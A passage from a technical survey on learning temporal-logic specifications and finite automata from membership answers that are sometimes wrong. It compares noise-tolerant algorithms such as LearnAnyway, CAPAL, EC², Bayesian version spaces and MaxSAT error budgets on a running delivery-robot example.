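When the distance is too small, the learner needs a more reliable source of correction than the person's verdicts. Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997) use equivalence queries for this in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*. Membership queries go to a malicious oracle like the one described earlier, which always gives the wrong verdict on a finite set of traces. Equivalence queries still get correct answers, so the learner knows the true verdict on any counterexample.

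The LearnAnyway procedure runs an ordinary learner that treats every answer as correct. It keeps separate lists of the person's verdicts and of counterexamples, and it doesn't ask about a trace that a counterexample has already classified. When a new counterexample contradicts an old verdict, LearnAnyway discards everything except the counterexamples and restarts the learner. Each restart exposes a wrong verdict, and the saved counterexample keeps that error from affecting the learner again, so the number of restarts can't exceed the number of traces that the person misjudges.

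Suppose the person wants C and misjudges only t3. The learner fits the wrong verdict and eventually proposes C′, the formula that differs from C only on t3. The equivalence query returns t3 as a counterexample. The learner then restarts with t3 marked acceptable and finds C.

This works only if the hypothesis class includes formulas like C′. Until the restart, the answers fit C′ and not C, so the learner must be able to represent C′ without a much larger hypothesis. With only A to E available, it might propose E and receive a counterexample with two idle steps. No candidate accepts a trace with two idle steps and rejects a trace with one, so the learner would have no hypothesis that fits the answers. The new trace doesn't contradict any stored verdict, so it wouldn't trigger a restart.

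A finite automaton can accommodate exceptions with only a modest increase in size. Angluin and colleagues use this property to prove that a learner can identify any automaton exactly, even when some traces are misjudged every time. The running time is polynomial in the size of the automaton, the length of the longest counterexample, and the number of misjudged traces plus their total length. For some other classes, the number of queries must grow exponentially with the number of errors.

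The number of errors must also be finite. Someone who thinks a robot has failed whenever it stays idle for a whole trace, whatever the length, is wrong about infinitely many traces. If no execution lasts longer than ten steps, this person makes at most ten errors, but the learner may have to restart for each one.

### Comparing states instead of trusting verdicts

*Towards Persistent Noise-Tolerant Active Learning of Regular Languages with Class Query* (Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez, 2026) presents CAPAL, an algorithm that learns finite automata by combining counterexamples with redundancy across traces. CAPAL assumes that each verdict is wrong with an average probability η below ½ and that asking again would give the same wrong verdict, so it stores the first answer for each trace and never repeats a question.

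An automaton for C needs two states, "nothing owed" and "delivery owed". The opening p leads to "delivery owed", while d and p,d both lead to "nothing owed". A learner can't observe the state directly, but if two openings lead to the same state, any continuation has the same correct verdict after both. CAPAL uses this to test whether openings u and v lead to the same state.

1. It takes m continuations and attaches each of them to both u and v.
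2. It counts how often the stored verdicts on the two resulting traces disagree.
3. If the share of disagreements is above a threshold, it treats the states as different.

Some disagreement between stored verdicts is normal even when the state is the same. The correct verdicts then agree, so the stored ones disagree only if exactly one of them is wrong. If the error rate is η, each verdict is the only wrong one with probability η(1 − η), so the expected disagreement is 2η(1 − η), or 18% at a 10% error rate. If a continuation separates the two states, the stored verdicts disagree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 82% of the time at the same error rate.

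The threshold is 2η(1 − η) plus a tolerance for chance,

τ = min{τ_max, √(ln(2/α)/(2m))},

where α is the acceptable probability of separating two openings that belong together and τ_max is a fixed cap. CAPAL estimates η from a small number of questions and deliberately errs on the high side, which makes false separations less likely.

The cap makes it more likely that two openings that belong together will be separated. With eight continuations and α at 5%, the square root is 0.48, which would put the threshold at 66%. In an example from Chen and colleagues, with a 10% error rate and apparently eight continuations, the threshold is 30%, presumably because of the cap. Three disagreements out of eight are then enough to separate two openings. If the errors are independent, this happens to 16% of the pairs that belong together.

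CAPAL next checks that the states are consistent. If two openings seem to lead to the same state, but the same next event takes them to different states, the openings must lead to different states too. CAPAL separates them using a discrimination tree. Each leaf of the tree is a state, and each branching point holds a continuation that separates the states below it. CAPAL finds the continuation that separates the two later states and puts the event in front of it, which gives a continuation that separates the original openings. An automaton with n states needs at most n − 1 of these separating continuations.

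When the automaton is complete, CAPAL marks each state as accepting or rejecting by a majority of its stored verdicts and makes an equivalence query. A counterexample overrides the stored verdict on the same trace. CAPAL then looks for the first step where the automaton moves to the wrong state and keeps the rest of the trace as a new separating continuation. If every move is right, only the final state's mark is wrong, and CAPAL changes it.

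In the worked example, the automaton should accept words with an even number of a's, but the stored verdict on the one-letter word "a" is wrong. CAPAL finds the two correct states but marks both as accepting. The equivalence query returns "a" as a counterexample, and CAPAL produces the right automaton in the next round.

This is an easy case for the test of states, because every continuation separates "even" from "odd". For the delivery robot, only idle continuations separate "nothing owed" from "delivery owed", because any pickup or delivery makes the final verdict the same for both states. If two of the eight continuations are idle, a 30% threshold misses the difference 44% of the time. With random three-step continuations, only one in 64 is idle, and the expected disagreement rises from 18% to 19%. Chen and colleagues prove that the number of continuations needed grows with the inverse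 square of this gap, but they treat that number as a constant in their comparison with ordinary learners, even though it could be very large for a specification like C.

### How well CAPAL works with a language model

Chen and colleagues collected 200 automata with 2 to 50 states from a textbook, an online library of text patterns and a dataset of patterns described in English. GPT-4o read a short description of each language and answered the membership queries. They compared CAPAL with LearnAnyway and with two learners that trust every answer, L\* and a more efficient successor called TTT. The table gives the share of automata that three of the learners identified exactly. TTT did slightly better than L\* throughout.

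| How the model answered | Wrong answers | L\* | LearnAnyway | CAPAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 15.6% | 7% | 11% | 25% |
| After step-by-step reasoning | 6.8% | 39% | 50% | 57% |
| Reasoning plus a second check | 4.4% | 43% | 71% | 68% |
| Reasoning plus contrasting examples | 4.7% | 54% | 71% | 82% |
| By writing one program to judge all words | 1.3% | 68% | 79% | 93% |

The success rates are all multiples of 1/28, which suggests that they cover 28 automata, not 200. If so, CAPAL succeeded on 26 automata and LearnAnyway on 22 in the last row, while CAPAL was one automaton behind in the row with a second check. However, CAPAL used fewer model calls with step-by-step reasoning, averaging 31 per automaton compared with 53 for LearnAnyway.

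By the theorem, CAPAL should nearly always succeed at error rates like these, yet it failed on most of the automata when the model answered directly. Chen and colleagues don't explain the failures. One likely reason is that a model's errors cluster on related words, whereas the test of states depends on errors being scattered. In a separate illustration, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini whether binary numbers were divisible by three, repeating the question 30 times for each number. The model was wrong more than half the time for several numbers, so a majority vote would have failed for those numbers.

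Chen and colleagues also tested CAPAL with artificial error rates of up to 20%. As the error rate rose, CAPAL needed fewer membership queries than LearnAnyway. Above about 18%, a method that learns from a fixed set of labelled examples used fewer queries than CAPAL. But they describe CAPAL's query totals only as below 50,000, which doesn't indicate how many queries a person would be willing to answer.

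### Who could answer the equivalence queries?

CAPAL's final automaton is guaranteed to be correct only because a perfect equivalence oracle has approved it. The membership answers reduce the number of counterexamples that CAPAL needs, but they don't contribute to the guarantee. The same is true of LearnAnyway.

The capture-the-flag study suggests that a person is poorly suited to this role. The same misconception could also affect both kinds of answer. For example, someone who thinks that an idle robot has failed would approve E.

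Chen and colleagues suggest using a simulator, for example one that tests candidate rules for a self-driving car and returns bad trajectories. A simulator can show what happens under a candidate rule, but it can check whether the result is acceptable only if someone has already programmed the criterion. That works for collisions or failure to reach a goal, but not when the dispute is about whether a robot is allowed to idle.

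A test suite has the same problem with labels, and it can also miss the relevant traces. Roy and Huang used random traces with correct labels to check formulas learned in runs that stopped too early. On free traces, 60 tests exposed all 44 wrong formulas. In the simulated environments, 60 tests exposed 3 of 135, and 300 tests exposed 21. A suite of difficult cases that several people agreed on beforehand would probably do better, but it would still be reliable only for the traces in it.

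Chen and colleagues tested an oracle that misses existing counterexamples up to 10% of the time. CAPAL still succeeded in roughly 80% to 95% of runs, and asking each equivalence query up to four times brought this close to 100%. But they assumed that misses were independent of each other, an assumption they reject for membership queries. A person who overlooks a flaw once may well overlook it again when the query is repeated.

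Without equivalence queries, a learner may have to accept an approximate result. Angluin and colleagues cite an algorithm by Ron and Rubinfeld that learns automata from membership queries alone, even at high rates of random persistent error. Its result is only meant to agree with the correct automaton on most random words. By this standard, E would be an acceptable substitute for C on random traces of any length.

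### Choosing questions when some answers will be wrong

The distance condition determines which traces are useful once the learner has asked about them, but not which to ask about first. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, turn this choice into a problem without errors. They make a copy of each candidate for each pattern of mistakes the person might make, then look for questions that reveal which candidate the true copy belongs to.

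Suppose only A and C are left, and the person misjudges exactly one of the six traces, with each trace equally likely to be the one. This gives six copies of A and six of C, one for each possible mistake. The EC² algorithm draws a line between every copy of A and every copy of C, making 36 lines. An answer eliminates the copies that contradict it, along with every line attached to them. EC² asks the question that eliminates the most lines on average, with each line weighted by the probabilities of its two copies.

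Asking about t3 eliminates 31 of the 36 lines, whatever the answer. Asking about t1, where A and C agree, eliminates 15 on average. If the person says yes to t3, five copies of C and one of A remain. If they then say no to t4, the last copy of A is eliminated, and the learner can stop without identifying which trace the person misjudges. If they say yes to t4, one copy of each formula remains, and asking about t6 distinguishes them.

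Generalized binary search counts every eliminated copy equally, so it can waste questions on locating the mistake. Golovin and colleagues construct a case with n possibilities in which one question is enough, but binary search needs about n/2 on average. They also simulated people choosing between lotteries, with some randomness in the choices, and tried to identify which of four economic theories produced the choices. Binary search did worse than random questions, while a fast approximation of EC² did better. They then used the approximation to classify 11 real people with 30 questions each. Nobody knew which theory was right for those people, so this last experiment doesn't measure accuracy.

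EC² is guaranteed to ask, on average, at most 2 ln(1/p_min) + 1 times as many questions as the best possible strategy, where p_min is the probability of the least likely copy. With 12 equally likely copies, the factor is about 6, which is a weak guarantee when there are only six traces. With 5.1 million equally likely formulas and one error somewhere among 5,000 traces, it is about 49. The learner would also have to handle some 25 billion copies, so the exact version is infeasible for searches as large as Roy and Huang's. The bound may also be too optimistic, because its proof uses a general theorem from an early version of *Adaptive Submodularity*, and a later version gives only a squared-logarithmic factor for the general problem.

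Careful questioning can't separate two specifications if their correct verdicts differ on too few tests. If the person wants A and misjudges t1, the six verdicts are the same as if they wanted B and misjudged t6. As *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* points out, a learner may then be unable to rule out error even after running every test. Golovin and colleagues therefore set a different goal, which is to stop once further answers could no longer change the learner's decision, even if the learner is not certain that the decision is right.

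A copy can also represent a repeated mistake. A designer who expects some people to object to idle robots can add a copy of C that answers no to every idle trace. The learner would then treat the whole misconception as one possibility instead of a long series of unlikely errors. But that copy gives the same answers as E on every trace with at least one step, so the choice between them depends on which had the higher prior probability.

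## How do probabilities keep the intended formula in play?

EC² handles wrong answers by copying each formula once for every pattern of mistakes, and the number of copies soon becomes unmanageable. If the mistakes are independent slips, the learner can instead keep a single probability for each formula. An answer that contradicts a formula lowers its probability without setting it to zero. The result is a probabilistic version space.

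### What one answer does to a formula

Suppose each answer is wrong with probability p, which is below ½. If φ is the intended formula, the person gives the answer that φ predicts with probability 1 − p and the opposite answer with probability p. By Bayes' rule, the learner multiplies the weight of φ by 1 − p when φ agrees with an answer and by p when it disagrees. After n answers, k of which contradict φ, the weight is

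w(φ) = prior(φ) × (1 − p)^(n − k) × p^k.

Dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights gives the probabilities. Every formula faces the same n answers, so a factor of (1 − p)^n cancels out of any comparison, which leaves

log w(φ) = log prior(φ) − k log((1 − p)/p) + constant.

A formula's score starts at the logarithm of its prior probability and drops by a fixed amount for each answer the formula disagrees with. At an error rate of 10%, one disagreement divides the formula's weight by 9 relative to a formula that agrees. The divisor is 4 at an error rate of 20% and 49 at 2%. As the error rate approaches zero, the divisor grows without limit, and the probabilistic version space becomes a hard one, in which a single disagreement eliminates a formula. With equal priors, the most probable formula is the one that contradicts the fewest answers.

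If a formula starts with a positive probability, no finite number of answers can reduce that probability to zero, and later answers can always raise it again. Nothing more is guaranteed, so the intended formula's probability can still become too small to matter. A formula outside the hypothesis class starts with zero probability and stays there.

The prior can decide between two formulas when their likelihoods are close. If the person misjudges only t3, C contradicts one more answer than the larger formula E. At p = 0.1, that extra contradiction makes C's likelihood 9 times smaller than E's. But C is three nodes smaller, so a prior that halves with each extra node favors C by 8 to 1. E is still slightly more probable, by 9 to 8.

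### The delivery robot again

Let A to D start with equal probabilities, and let p be 0.1. The person wants C, "every pickup has a delivery with it or after it", but wrongly rejects the idle trace t3. All the other answers are correct.

| After the answer | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| t3 no (wrong) | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| t1 yes | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
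| t4 no | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| t6 no | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| t2 no | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| t5 yes | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.001 |

In a hard version space, the first answer would have removed C. Here C's probability falls to 4%, equals A's two answers later, and becomes the highest when the person rejects t6 (d,p), which A accepts. The order of the answers affects only the intermediate rows, because the final weights depend only on the number of disagreements.

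C's probability then levels off. A, B and C agree with each other on t2 and t5, so those two answers count only against D. C still has one disagreement and A and B have two each, which makes C nine times as likely as either of them. Even if D's probability fell to zero, C's could not exceed 9/11, or about 0.82.

To make progress, the learner needs to ask about a trace on which C differs from both A and B, such as d,p,d,p, which A and B accept and C rejects because of the last pickup. A correct "no" would raise C's probability to 0.97. Asking about t3 again would probably lower it. If the person repeats the mistake, the learner counts it as a second, independent piece of evidence, and C drops to 0.33, level with A and B.

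C's probability of 0.82 also depends on the assumed error rate. With the same six answers, C ends at 0.96 if the learner assumes a 2% error rate and at 0.66 if it assumes 20%. The formulas rank the same in all three cases, but a learner that stops at 95% would stop only with the 2% rate.

The learner can use different error rates for different traces. A designer who expects people to misjudge idle robots could set the rate for t3 at 40% and leave the rest at 10%. The wrong answer would then lower C's probability by a factor of only 1.5 relative to the formulas that agree with that answer, and C would end at 0.96. The rates can also depend on the correct verdict. If a person wrongly accepts 20% of bad traces but wrongly rejects only 2% of good ones, a "no" favours the formulas that reject the trace by 40 to 1, while a "yes" favours those that accept it by only about 5 to 1.

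### Which trace should the learner ask about?

Let q be the total probability of the candidates that accept a trace. Uncertainty sampling picks the trace whose q is closest to ½. Another approach is to maximise the expected information gain, which is the average reduction in uncertainty about the intended formula, measured in bits. To compute it, let H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x), the uncertainty about a yes-or-no outcome that has probability x. The learner expects a "yes" with probability r = q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p, and the expected gain is

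H(r) − H(p).

The first term is the uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the part of that uncertainty that comes from the person's errors and carries no information about the formula. If p is the same for every trace, the second term is constant and the trace with r closest to ½ also has q closest to ½, so the two rules choose the same trace.

Uncertainty sampling and information gain can rank queries differently when error rates vary. Suppose only formulas A and C remain, and they are equally likely. Both t4 (p,d,p) and t6 separate A from C, so q is ½ for each and uncertainty sampling ranks them equally. But if the person misjudges t4 40% of the time and t6 only 2% of the time, an answer about t4 gives 0.03 bits of information and one about t6 gives 0.86. The learner would need about thirty answers about t4 to learn as much as from one about t6.

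Some versions of uncertainty sampling use r, the predicted answer, instead of q, and this can make them choose the bad question. If A has probability 0.6 and C has 0.4, the predicted chance of a "yes" is 0.52 for t4 and 0.60 for t6. The answer to t4 looks more uncertain only because the person is so unreliable on it.

The learner needs an error rate for each trace to use information gain this way, but the surveys of temporal logic don't provide one. Even a rough guess that traces ending on a pickup are harder to judge would be better than treating all traces alike.

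### An ideal number of answers

A question yields at most 1 − H(p) bits, reached when q is ½. That maximum is 0.71 bits at an error rate of 5%, 0.53 at 10% and 0.28 at 20%. Identifying one of the 5.1 million formulas in Roy and Huang's largest searches takes at most log₂ 5,100,000, or 22.3 bits. Dividing 22.3 by the maximum for each error rate gives about 31 answers at 5%, 42 at 10% and 80 at 20%.

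This idealised calculation assumes that every question splits the remaining probability evenly, that errors are independent, and that the learner knows their rate. It also leaves out the extra answers needed to be confident in the result. However, many of the 5.1 million formulas are equivalent, which lowers the number of answers needed. If only one in ten had a distinct meaning, the learner would need 19 bits of information, or 36 answers at an error rate of 10%.

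The algorithms in the literature come with proofs of how close they get to such figures, each under its own conditions.

### Nowak's reweighted search

Nowak's alternative to repeating questions also gives each candidate a weight. The learner asks about the trace on which the candidates' weighted vote is closest to a tie. It then multiplies the weight of each candidate that agrees with the answer by 1 − β and the weight of each other candidate by β. When the questions end, it reports the candidate with the largest weight. The learner may not know the error rate, so it uses a chosen value β instead, which Nowak requires to be larger than α, the highest error rate on any question.

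In the running example, the four candidates are equally likely, so the odds against C are 3 to 1. The learner asks about t3, and the person answers correctly 90% of the time.

| β | Odds against C after a "yes" | After a "no" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.16 | 57 | 5.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 27 | 3.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 12 | 1.9 |

Nowak proves that if the assumed error rate β is at least the true rate α, the average odds against the intended candidate never rise, whatever questions the learner asks. A learner that underestimates the error rate gives too much weight to wrong answers, and these average odds rise. It is therefore safer to overestimate the error rate than to underestimate it.

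This result doesn't say how fast the odds fall. To prove a rate, Nowak adds some randomness to the choice of questions. When two questions get nearly the same verdicts from the candidates but the weighted votes on them point strongly in opposite directions, the learner tosses a coin between them. After n answers, the probability that the leading candidate is wrong is then at most Ne^(−λn), where N is the number of candidates and

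λ = min{(1 − c\*)/2, ¼} × (1 − β(1 − α)/(1 − β) − α(1 − β)/β).

The number c\* lies between 0 and 1. It is zero if questions can be drawn at random so that "yes" is the correct answer half the time under every candidate. At an error rate of 10%, the best β is 0.25 and λ is at most 0.1. With λ at that maximum, 5.1 million candidates and a 5% chance of failure require 185 answers. Under Nowak's bound for repetition, each question is asked 116 times, so even a perfect search with 23 questions would need over 2,600 answers.

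The theorem has a condition that temporal formulas can easily violate. It must be possible to get from any question to any other in steps that each change the verdict of at most one candidate (apart from candidates that are exact opposites). A to D fail this test. Of the four, only D accepts traces with a pickup and no delivery, and moving from such a trace to any other kind changes the verdicts of at least two candidates. The value of c\* is not a problem, since all four candidates give opposite verdicts on t3 and t4, and an even mix of the two makes it zero. The 185 answers therefore indicate what reweighting can achieve, but are not a guarantee for a temporal learner.

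Nowak has a fallback for cases where the condition fails or the correct candidate isn't in the class. The learner uses a third of its questions for the reweighted search, which selects one candidate. It uses another third on random traces and selects the candidate with the fewest mistakes on them. It uses the last third on traces where these two candidates disagree, and keeps the one that makes fewer mistakes there. On average, the share of random traces that the final choice misclassifies is at most √(3/n) higher than the better candidate's share, where n is the number of answers. This margin is 10 percentage points with 300 answers and 43 with 16, so the bound is too loose to be useful in a short session.

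### Searching first, then confirming

Naghshvar, Javidi and Chaudhuri (2013), in *Noisy Bayesian Active Learning*, argue that Nowak's strategies generally use more questions than necessary. Their learner starts with equal priors and is given the error rates, which may differ between "yes" and "no". The method assumes that the correct candidate is in the class and that errors are independent even when a question is repeated. To choose a question, the learner measures how far each candidate's prediction differs from the average prediction of all its rivals, weights these differences by the candidates' probabilities, and picks the question with the largest total. It stops when one candidate's probability reaches 1 − ε.

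Naghshvar and colleagues also prove that no strategy can do much better, on average, than

log₂ M / C + log₂(1/ε) / C₁

questions when M is large and ε is small. Here M is the number of candidates, C is 1 − H(p), and C₁ is (1 − 2p) log₂((1 − p)/p). The first term is the cost of finding the right candidate, and for M = 5.1 million it is the ideal count from before. The second term is the cost of becoming confident. Once one candidate leads, the learner can ask questions on which the leader stands alone against all the others. At an error rate of 10%, a correct answer raises the logarithm of its odds by 3.2 bits and a wrong one lowers it by the same amount, which makes an average rise of 2.5 bits. Confirming the leader to 95% therefore adds only about two answers, for a total of 44.

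Their learner approaches this optimum in classes they call sample-rich, where every division of the candidates into an accepting and a rejecting group occurs on some question. Temporal formulas can't be divided in every way, because their meanings overlap. Four candidates have 14 possible divisions, but the delivery robot's traces produce only seven of them for A to D. For instance, no trace satisfies A and D but not B, because a delivery that doesn't come before the first pickup must come with it or after it.

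Even for sample-rich classes, 44 is a limiting value. The bound that Naghshvar and colleagues prove for every M adds a constant of about 3,000 at an error rate of 10%. For a much broader group of classes, where some pair of questions singles out each candidate, the bound grows with M log M and would exceed 200 million questions here. These numbers reflect the method of proof more than the learner's behaviour. Naghshvar and colleagues' rule needed fewer questions than Nowak's randomised rule in simulations with small sample-rich classes, an error rate of 20% and, in most runs, five candidates. They warn that comparing the upper bounds doesn't establish which method is better.

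### Searching a graph

The tightest bounds come from a search with more informative answers. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (Emamjomeh-Zadeh, Kempe and Singhal, 2017) treats the candidates as the vertices of a graph. The learner names a vertex, and a correct answer either confirms that it is the target or gives an edge that begins a shortest path from it to the target. The answer is wrong with a fixed probability below ½, and an adversary may choose which wrong answer the learner receives.

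The learner gives every vertex a weight and asks about the weighted median, the vertex with the smallest weighted sum of distances to all the others. After each answer, it multiplies the weights of vertices consistent with the answer by the probability of a correct answer and all other weights by the error rate. If the median holds at least half the total weight, another question about it might not reduce the total enough, so the learner marks it as a likely target and sets its weight to zero. Later, the learner searches again among only the marked vertices and tests the few that remain by asking about each one repeatedly.

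For n vertices, an error rate p and a permitted failure probability δ, the average number of questions is at most

(1 − δ) log₂ n / (1 − H(p)) + o(log n) + O(log²(1/δ)).

The first term is essentially the ideal count, and the other two matter less as n grows. Simply repeating a question doesn't work in this setting because several edges may be correct answers to it, so the repeated answers need not produce a majority.

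Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański (2021), in *Noisy searching*, get similar bounds from a simpler algorithm that never sets vertices aside. They also show that a search with a known prior μ takes at most (H(μ) + log₂(1/δ) + 1)/(1 − H(p)) questions on average, where H(μ) is the uncertainty of the prior in bits. For 5.1 million equally likely candidates, a 10% error rate and a 5% failure probability, this gives 52 questions. If half the prior probability were spread over 1,000 short formulas and the other half over the rest, the number would fall to 42. A sensible prior can therefore save about as many answers as a confirmation phase requires. Prompted by a flaw in an earlier proof, Dereniowski and colleagues also warn that dividing the information needed by the average gain per answer does not by itself prove a bound, and that a careful argument may add further terms.

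These bounds don't apply to membership queries, because a "yes" to a trace doesn't point from one formula towards another. The counterpart for specifications would be to show the person a candidate formula and ask which small change would bring it closer to what they want. That is a kind of equivalence query with a hint, and the evidence on how people read formulas suggests they would often answer incorrectly.

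### A probabilistic learner for temporal logic

The best-developed use of such probabilities in temporal logic is Bayesian specification inference, which Shah, Kamath and colleagues introduced in 2018 to learn tasks from demonstrations. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) extended it to learn from unacceptable executions as well. The robot that learned to set a dinner table used the same model but also asked questions.

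Every candidate has the form φ_global ∧ φ_eventual ∧ φ_order. The first part contains constraints that must always hold, such as G ¬collision. The second contains subtasks that must eventually happen, possibly under a condition. The third contains ordering clauses of the form ¬w₂ U w₁, which means w₂ cannot happen before w₁. Learning a task means choosing which clauses belong in each part. The prior includes each possible constraint and subtask with a fixed probability and draws the ordering at random, for example as one fixed sequence or as several independent sequences.

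The template keeps the search manageable, but it excludes many formulas. Of the running example's candidates, only A and D fit it. C applies "always" to a whole conditional requirement, but the template applies "always" only to basic facts. This learner would therefore give C a probability of zero from the start, and no answer could raise it.

The likelihood favours strict formulas. A formula with N clauses has 2^N possible patterns of satisfied and violated clauses, and only one of them satisfies the whole formula. Lacking better information, Shah and colleagues treat all the patterns as equally likely, so an execution is less likely to satisfy a stricter formula by chance. When an acceptable execution satisfies a candidate, the learner therefore gives that candidate a factor of 2^N, which doubles with each extra clause. If the candidate rejects the execution, the learner uses a small constant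 ε instead.

The table-setting paper by Shah and colleagues gives an example with two candidate formulas. Both forbid placing the fork and require the bowl, but the stricter one also requires the plate to be placed before the bowl. The stricter formula starts with a probability of 0.3 and the other with 0.7. Each demonstration that places the plate and then the bowl satisfies both formulas and doubles the odds of the stricter one, so its probability rises to 0.63 after two demonstrations. Doubling the odds makes some sense for demonstrations, because the person chooses them. It is harder to justify for a trace that the learner chose, because the person's verdict then depends only on whether the trace is acceptable, but the model uses the same factor for both.

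Rejected executions create a weaker preference in the opposite direction, toward formulas with fewer clauses. For a formula with N clauses, 2^N − 1 of the 2^N patterns violate at least one clause, so a formula with fewer clauses gains slightly more from correctly predicting a "no". This favors a two-clause formula over a three-clause one by a factor of 7/6.

To find the most uncertain execution, the robot tracks what each candidate still requires as the execution unfolds. It scores each possible ending as the total probability of the satisfied candidates minus that of the violated ones. It then plans how to reach the ending with the score closest to zero, where the probability of acceptance is closest to ½. In the example, placing the fork violates both candidates, and placing the plate and then the bowl satisfies both. Placing the bowl alone is the informative execution.

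Suppose the person wants the stricter formula but mistakenly accepts this execution. If ε is 0.01, a value chosen here for illustration, the odds shift towards the looser formula by a factor of 4/ε, or 400. The stricter formula remains possible, and a correct "no" to another bowl-only execution would shift the odds back by a factor of 114. A second correct "no" would more than make up for the mistake.

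But ε isn't a measured rate of human error. In the simple update at the start, a factor of 400 corresponds to one wrong answer in 401, and a factor of 114 to one in 115. The implied error rate therefore depends on the verdict and, through 2^N, on the number of clauses, not on how often the person errs. Shah and colleagues assume perfect assessments, so they didn't set or test ε as a protection against mistakes. It gives some protection only because it keeps the probabilities of violated formulas above zero.

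In simulations by Shah and colleagues, the learner that asked about uncertain executions ended with beliefs closer to the correct formula than one that saw only demonstrations, though both were about equally sure of their beliefs. Shah and colleagues suspect that near-identical demonstrations led the demonstration-only learner to favour overly strict formulas, as the doubling factor would cause it to do. With the 27 human teachers, the median overlap between the learned and the correct clauses was 83%.

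### Keeping weights for millions of formulas

The table-setting learner uses Markov chain Monte Carlo to estimate the probabilities of formulas in its template, rather than calculating a weight for every formula. This method moves at random from formula to formula, visits the more probable ones more often, and estimates each formula's probability from its share of visits. The designer can fix the running time in advance, but a formula with a low probability may get no visits and therefore an estimate of zero. The formula can reappear if the learner rebuilds its sample from the full record after each answer. But if the learner only reweights the formulas already in the sample, one wrong answer early on could remove the intended formula.

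A learner like Roy and Huang's could skip sampling in this step because it already lists its formulas one by one. With a single error rate, it would only need to count how many answers each formula disagrees with. At one byte per count, 5.1 million formulas would take about five megabytes. After each answer, the learner would evaluate every formula on the trace, reusing the results for smaller formulas to evaluate the larger ones built from them. Unlike the original learner, it would have to keep formulas that contradict an answer.

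Choosing the next question takes more work. Scoring a pool of 5,000 traces against 5.1 million formulas requires about 25 billion verdicts, which take up about three gigabytes at one bit each. The learner could instead draw 1,000 formulas at random according to their weights and use their verdicts to estimate q for each trace, with a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points. The sampling is harmless because it affects only the choice of the next question, and every formula keeps its count.

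Equivalent formulas can skew the prior. The formula d ∨ F d means the same as A, so if the prior treats all formulas equally, the meaning "a delivery happens" starts with two shares of the probability, while C may start with one. This favors specifications that can be written in more ways. A prior that gives larger formulas less probability reduces this effect. The learner can also group all formulas that give the same verdicts on the whole pool of traces and assign one prior to each group. Some groups would then contain formulas that differ on traces outside the pool, and the learner would need new traces to tell them apart.

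## Can a learner fit most of the answers instead of all of them?

A learner can also count the answers each formula contradicts and keep every formula whose count is within an error budget, without turning the counts into probabilities. A fixed budget k lets a formula contradict at most k answers, and a proportional budget κ lets it contradict at most a fraction κ of all answers. A budget of zero gives the hard version space again.

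When only the verdict on t3 is wrong among the six answers, C contradicts one answer, A and B contradict two each, and D contradicts four, as before. With a budget of zero contradicted answers, no candidate remains. A budget of one leaves only C, and a budget of two leaves A, B and C.

This works only if no candidate fits the wrong answer. E, the larger formula that also requires a delivery, contradicts none of the six answers. If the class includes E, a budget of one keeps both C and E, and no budget keeps C without E.

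### What is an error worth?

A preference for short formulas could decide between C and E. For example, the learner could score each formula by its size plus a fixed penalty for each answer it contradicts, then pick the formula with the lowest score.

| Formula | Size | Answers contradicted | Total at 2 nodes per error | At 3 | At 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| B | 5 | 2 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
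| C | 5 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| D | 3 | 4 | 11 | 15 | 19 |
| E | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

A, C and E tie when the penalty for each error equals that for three nodes. With a lower penalty per error A beats C, and with a higher one E beats C, so C is never the sole winner. A prior that halves with each node is equivalent to a penalty of 3.2 nodes per error when the error rate is 10%, which is why E came out slightly ahead of C earlier.

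Limiting the number of answers a formula may contradict can select C here, which a penalty for each contradicted answer can't do. If the learner takes the smallest formula that contradicts at most one answer, it gets C, because A contradicts more than one and E is larger than C.

That result depends on having only five candidates. In the full language of LTLf, the formula d, which means only that the first step has a delivery, has size 1 and contradicts one of the six answers, the "no" to t6 (d,p). With a budget of one error, the search would select d over C. The budget does harm even when all six answers are correct. In that case, the formula ¬p ("no pickup at the first step") contradicts only the answer for t6, so a search for the smallest formula within the budget would stop there. With so few traces, permitting one error is enough to produce a formula with no temporal operators.

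### Leaving the trade to a solver

Gaglione and colleagues search the full language with a MaxSAT solver, which takes hard constraints and weighted soft constraints. It looks for an assignment of truth values that satisfies every hard constraint and the greatest possible total weight of soft constraints.

For a given size n, the hard constraints describe a valid formula with n nodes, in which every node has one operator or proposition and the right operands. Other hard constraints set the truth value of each subformula at each step of each trace, following the rules of LTLf. The only soft constraints are one per trace, each requiring the whole formula to have that trace's labelled value at the first step. If each of the N traces' soft constraints has weight 1/N, the total weight satisfied is the share of traces that the formula classifies correctly.

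The search begins at size 1 and adds a node whenever the best formula of the current size misclassifies more than a share κ of the examples. It therefore returns a formula with the fewest errors at the smallest size that meets the threshold. It stops there even if a formula with one more node would have far fewer errors.

The weights don't have to be equal. A designer who distrusts the labels on idle traces could give those labels less weight, and the solver would then drop them first.

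The solver takes a long time to find large formulas, so Gaglione and colleagues also build decision trees from small ones. They look for a small formula that separates the positive traces from the negative ones reasonably well, divide the traces by whether they satisfy it, and repeat the process on each part. A branch ends when at most a fraction κ of its traces have the minority label. The finished tree is equivalent to one large formula and misclassifies at most a fraction κ of the whole sample. When choosing each split, they give the positive and negative traces equal total weight. Otherwise, in a sample with one positive trace and 99 negative ones, a formula that rejects every trace would score 99% accuracy without dividing the sample.

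They tested these methods in 2021 on the 148 sets of traces described earlier, with the original labels and with up to 5% of the labels flipped. They evidently counted each timeout as the full 900 seconds when averaging the times.

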